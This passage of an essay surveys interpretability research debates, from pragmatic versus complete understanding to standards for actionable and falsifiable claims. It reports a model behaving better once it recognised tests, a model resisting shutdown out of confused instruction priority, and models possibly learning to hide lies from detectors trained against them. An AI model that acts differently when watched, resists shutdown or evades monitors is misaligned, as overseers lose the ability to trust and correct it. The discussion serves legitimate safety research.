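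They also argue that partial understanding can be enough. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sometimes researchers don't need to examine activations at all. When Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down, the Google DeepMind team read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. It always complied once the prompt made this clear.

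Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older aim of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which requires many experiments and can give a misleading picture. Complete understanding would be like using a debugger, which lets a programmer see which assumptions were wrong. Gao's strongest argument is that researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing which changes in future models will break it. A method known only to work on today's models could fail without warning.

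The Sonnet 4.5 example supports both sides. Subtracting one direction took little understanding and exposed a problem the tests had missed. But Google DeepMind points out that it is hard to tell whether a change in behaviour occurs because the model is less aware of being tested or because the intervention had a side effect. Telling which may require more knowledge of the mechanism than finding the direction did.

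Gao agrees that researchers need measurements but prefers stricter tests of the explanations themselves. In one such test, researchers replace a model's activations with the values that an explanation predicts, and check whether the model still performs as well. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests that Gao knows of. Gao sees this as room for progress, and cites smaller circuits as a sign of progress. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. Gao's team has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team did this by training new models with few connections, so it has not shown that the circuits of ordinary models can be made that simple.

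One reader of Gao's essay objected that complete understanding is out of reach even if a person only has to answer one question at a time. To be certain of any answer, the person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might overturn it, and no person can keep track of that much detail. Another reader defended the ambitious aim, arguing that simple detectors stop working when developers train against them. If developers train a model until a lie detector no longer goes off, the model may learn to hide its lies from the detector. People who understood what caused the lying could correct the cause.

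The auditing results support the pragmatic side's view of present tools, since varied questioning usually worked better than those tools. The results are little evidence of what complete understanding would be worth, because nobody has it for a language model. Proxy tasks can also make a method look better than it is. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now", which could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss any model that deceives people more subtly. So the pragmatic approach is a sensible way to choose between methods today, but passing its tests can't establish that a model has no faults of a kind the testers never thought of.

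The two sides are closer than their names suggest. Google DeepMind accepts auditing games and predictions about interventions as proxy tasks, and both test understanding. It also writes that it would welcome a complex method from ambitious research if the method verifiably worked. An ambitious project can also have a clear test, such as ARC's AlgZoo challenge to estimate a small network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does.

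### Calls for useful and testable claims

Barez and colleagues note that several recent papers have asked interpretability researchers to meet higher standards. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want the field to judge work by whether it leads people to make decisions for purposes outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made. They grade this by concreteness, which is how precisely a paper specifies the action, and validation, which is how well it shows that the action works. For example, "The bank's network relies on postcode, which may matter for fairness" is neither concrete nor validated. A recommendation to retrain the network without postcodes is concrete, and it becomes validated if the bank does this and finds that the new network treats similar applicants from different areas alike.

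In their checklist, Orgad and colleagues also ask researchers to name their audience, test large models on realistic data, and beat standard methods such as prompting. The last requirement would be hard to meet, because prompting has often won in comparisons such as AxBench. They do not want every paper to meet the standard, and they call exploratory work essential. They say that the early research on circuits proposed no particular action but gave others something to build on.

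*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asks for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A falsifiable claim is one that a specific test could prove wrong. A reproducible claim still holds when researchers repeat the work or change the inputs, and a predictive claim identifies failures before anyone sees them.

One example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with a masculine article. A neuron is active whenever this happens, and someone claims the model assumes doctors are men. But if every doctor in the training data was a man and every man was a doctor, the neuron might represent either "doctor" or "male". Only a neuron that represents "doctor" would be evidence of bias. Sentences about female doctors or male nurses would distinguish the two explanations, because each explanation predicts different activity in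 the neuron.

These two standards favor different work. Claims about the modular addition network have survived attempts to falsify them and predicted the results of interventions, so they do well by Lee and colleagues' standard, but no bank or hospital would make a different decision because of them. Sonnet 4.5's developers learned something about it before release by subtracting a direction, although nobody could fully explain why the subtraction worked. Neither standard measures how much of a model someone understands, since a person could make a useful, well-tested claim about one input to the bank's network and know nothing else about the network.
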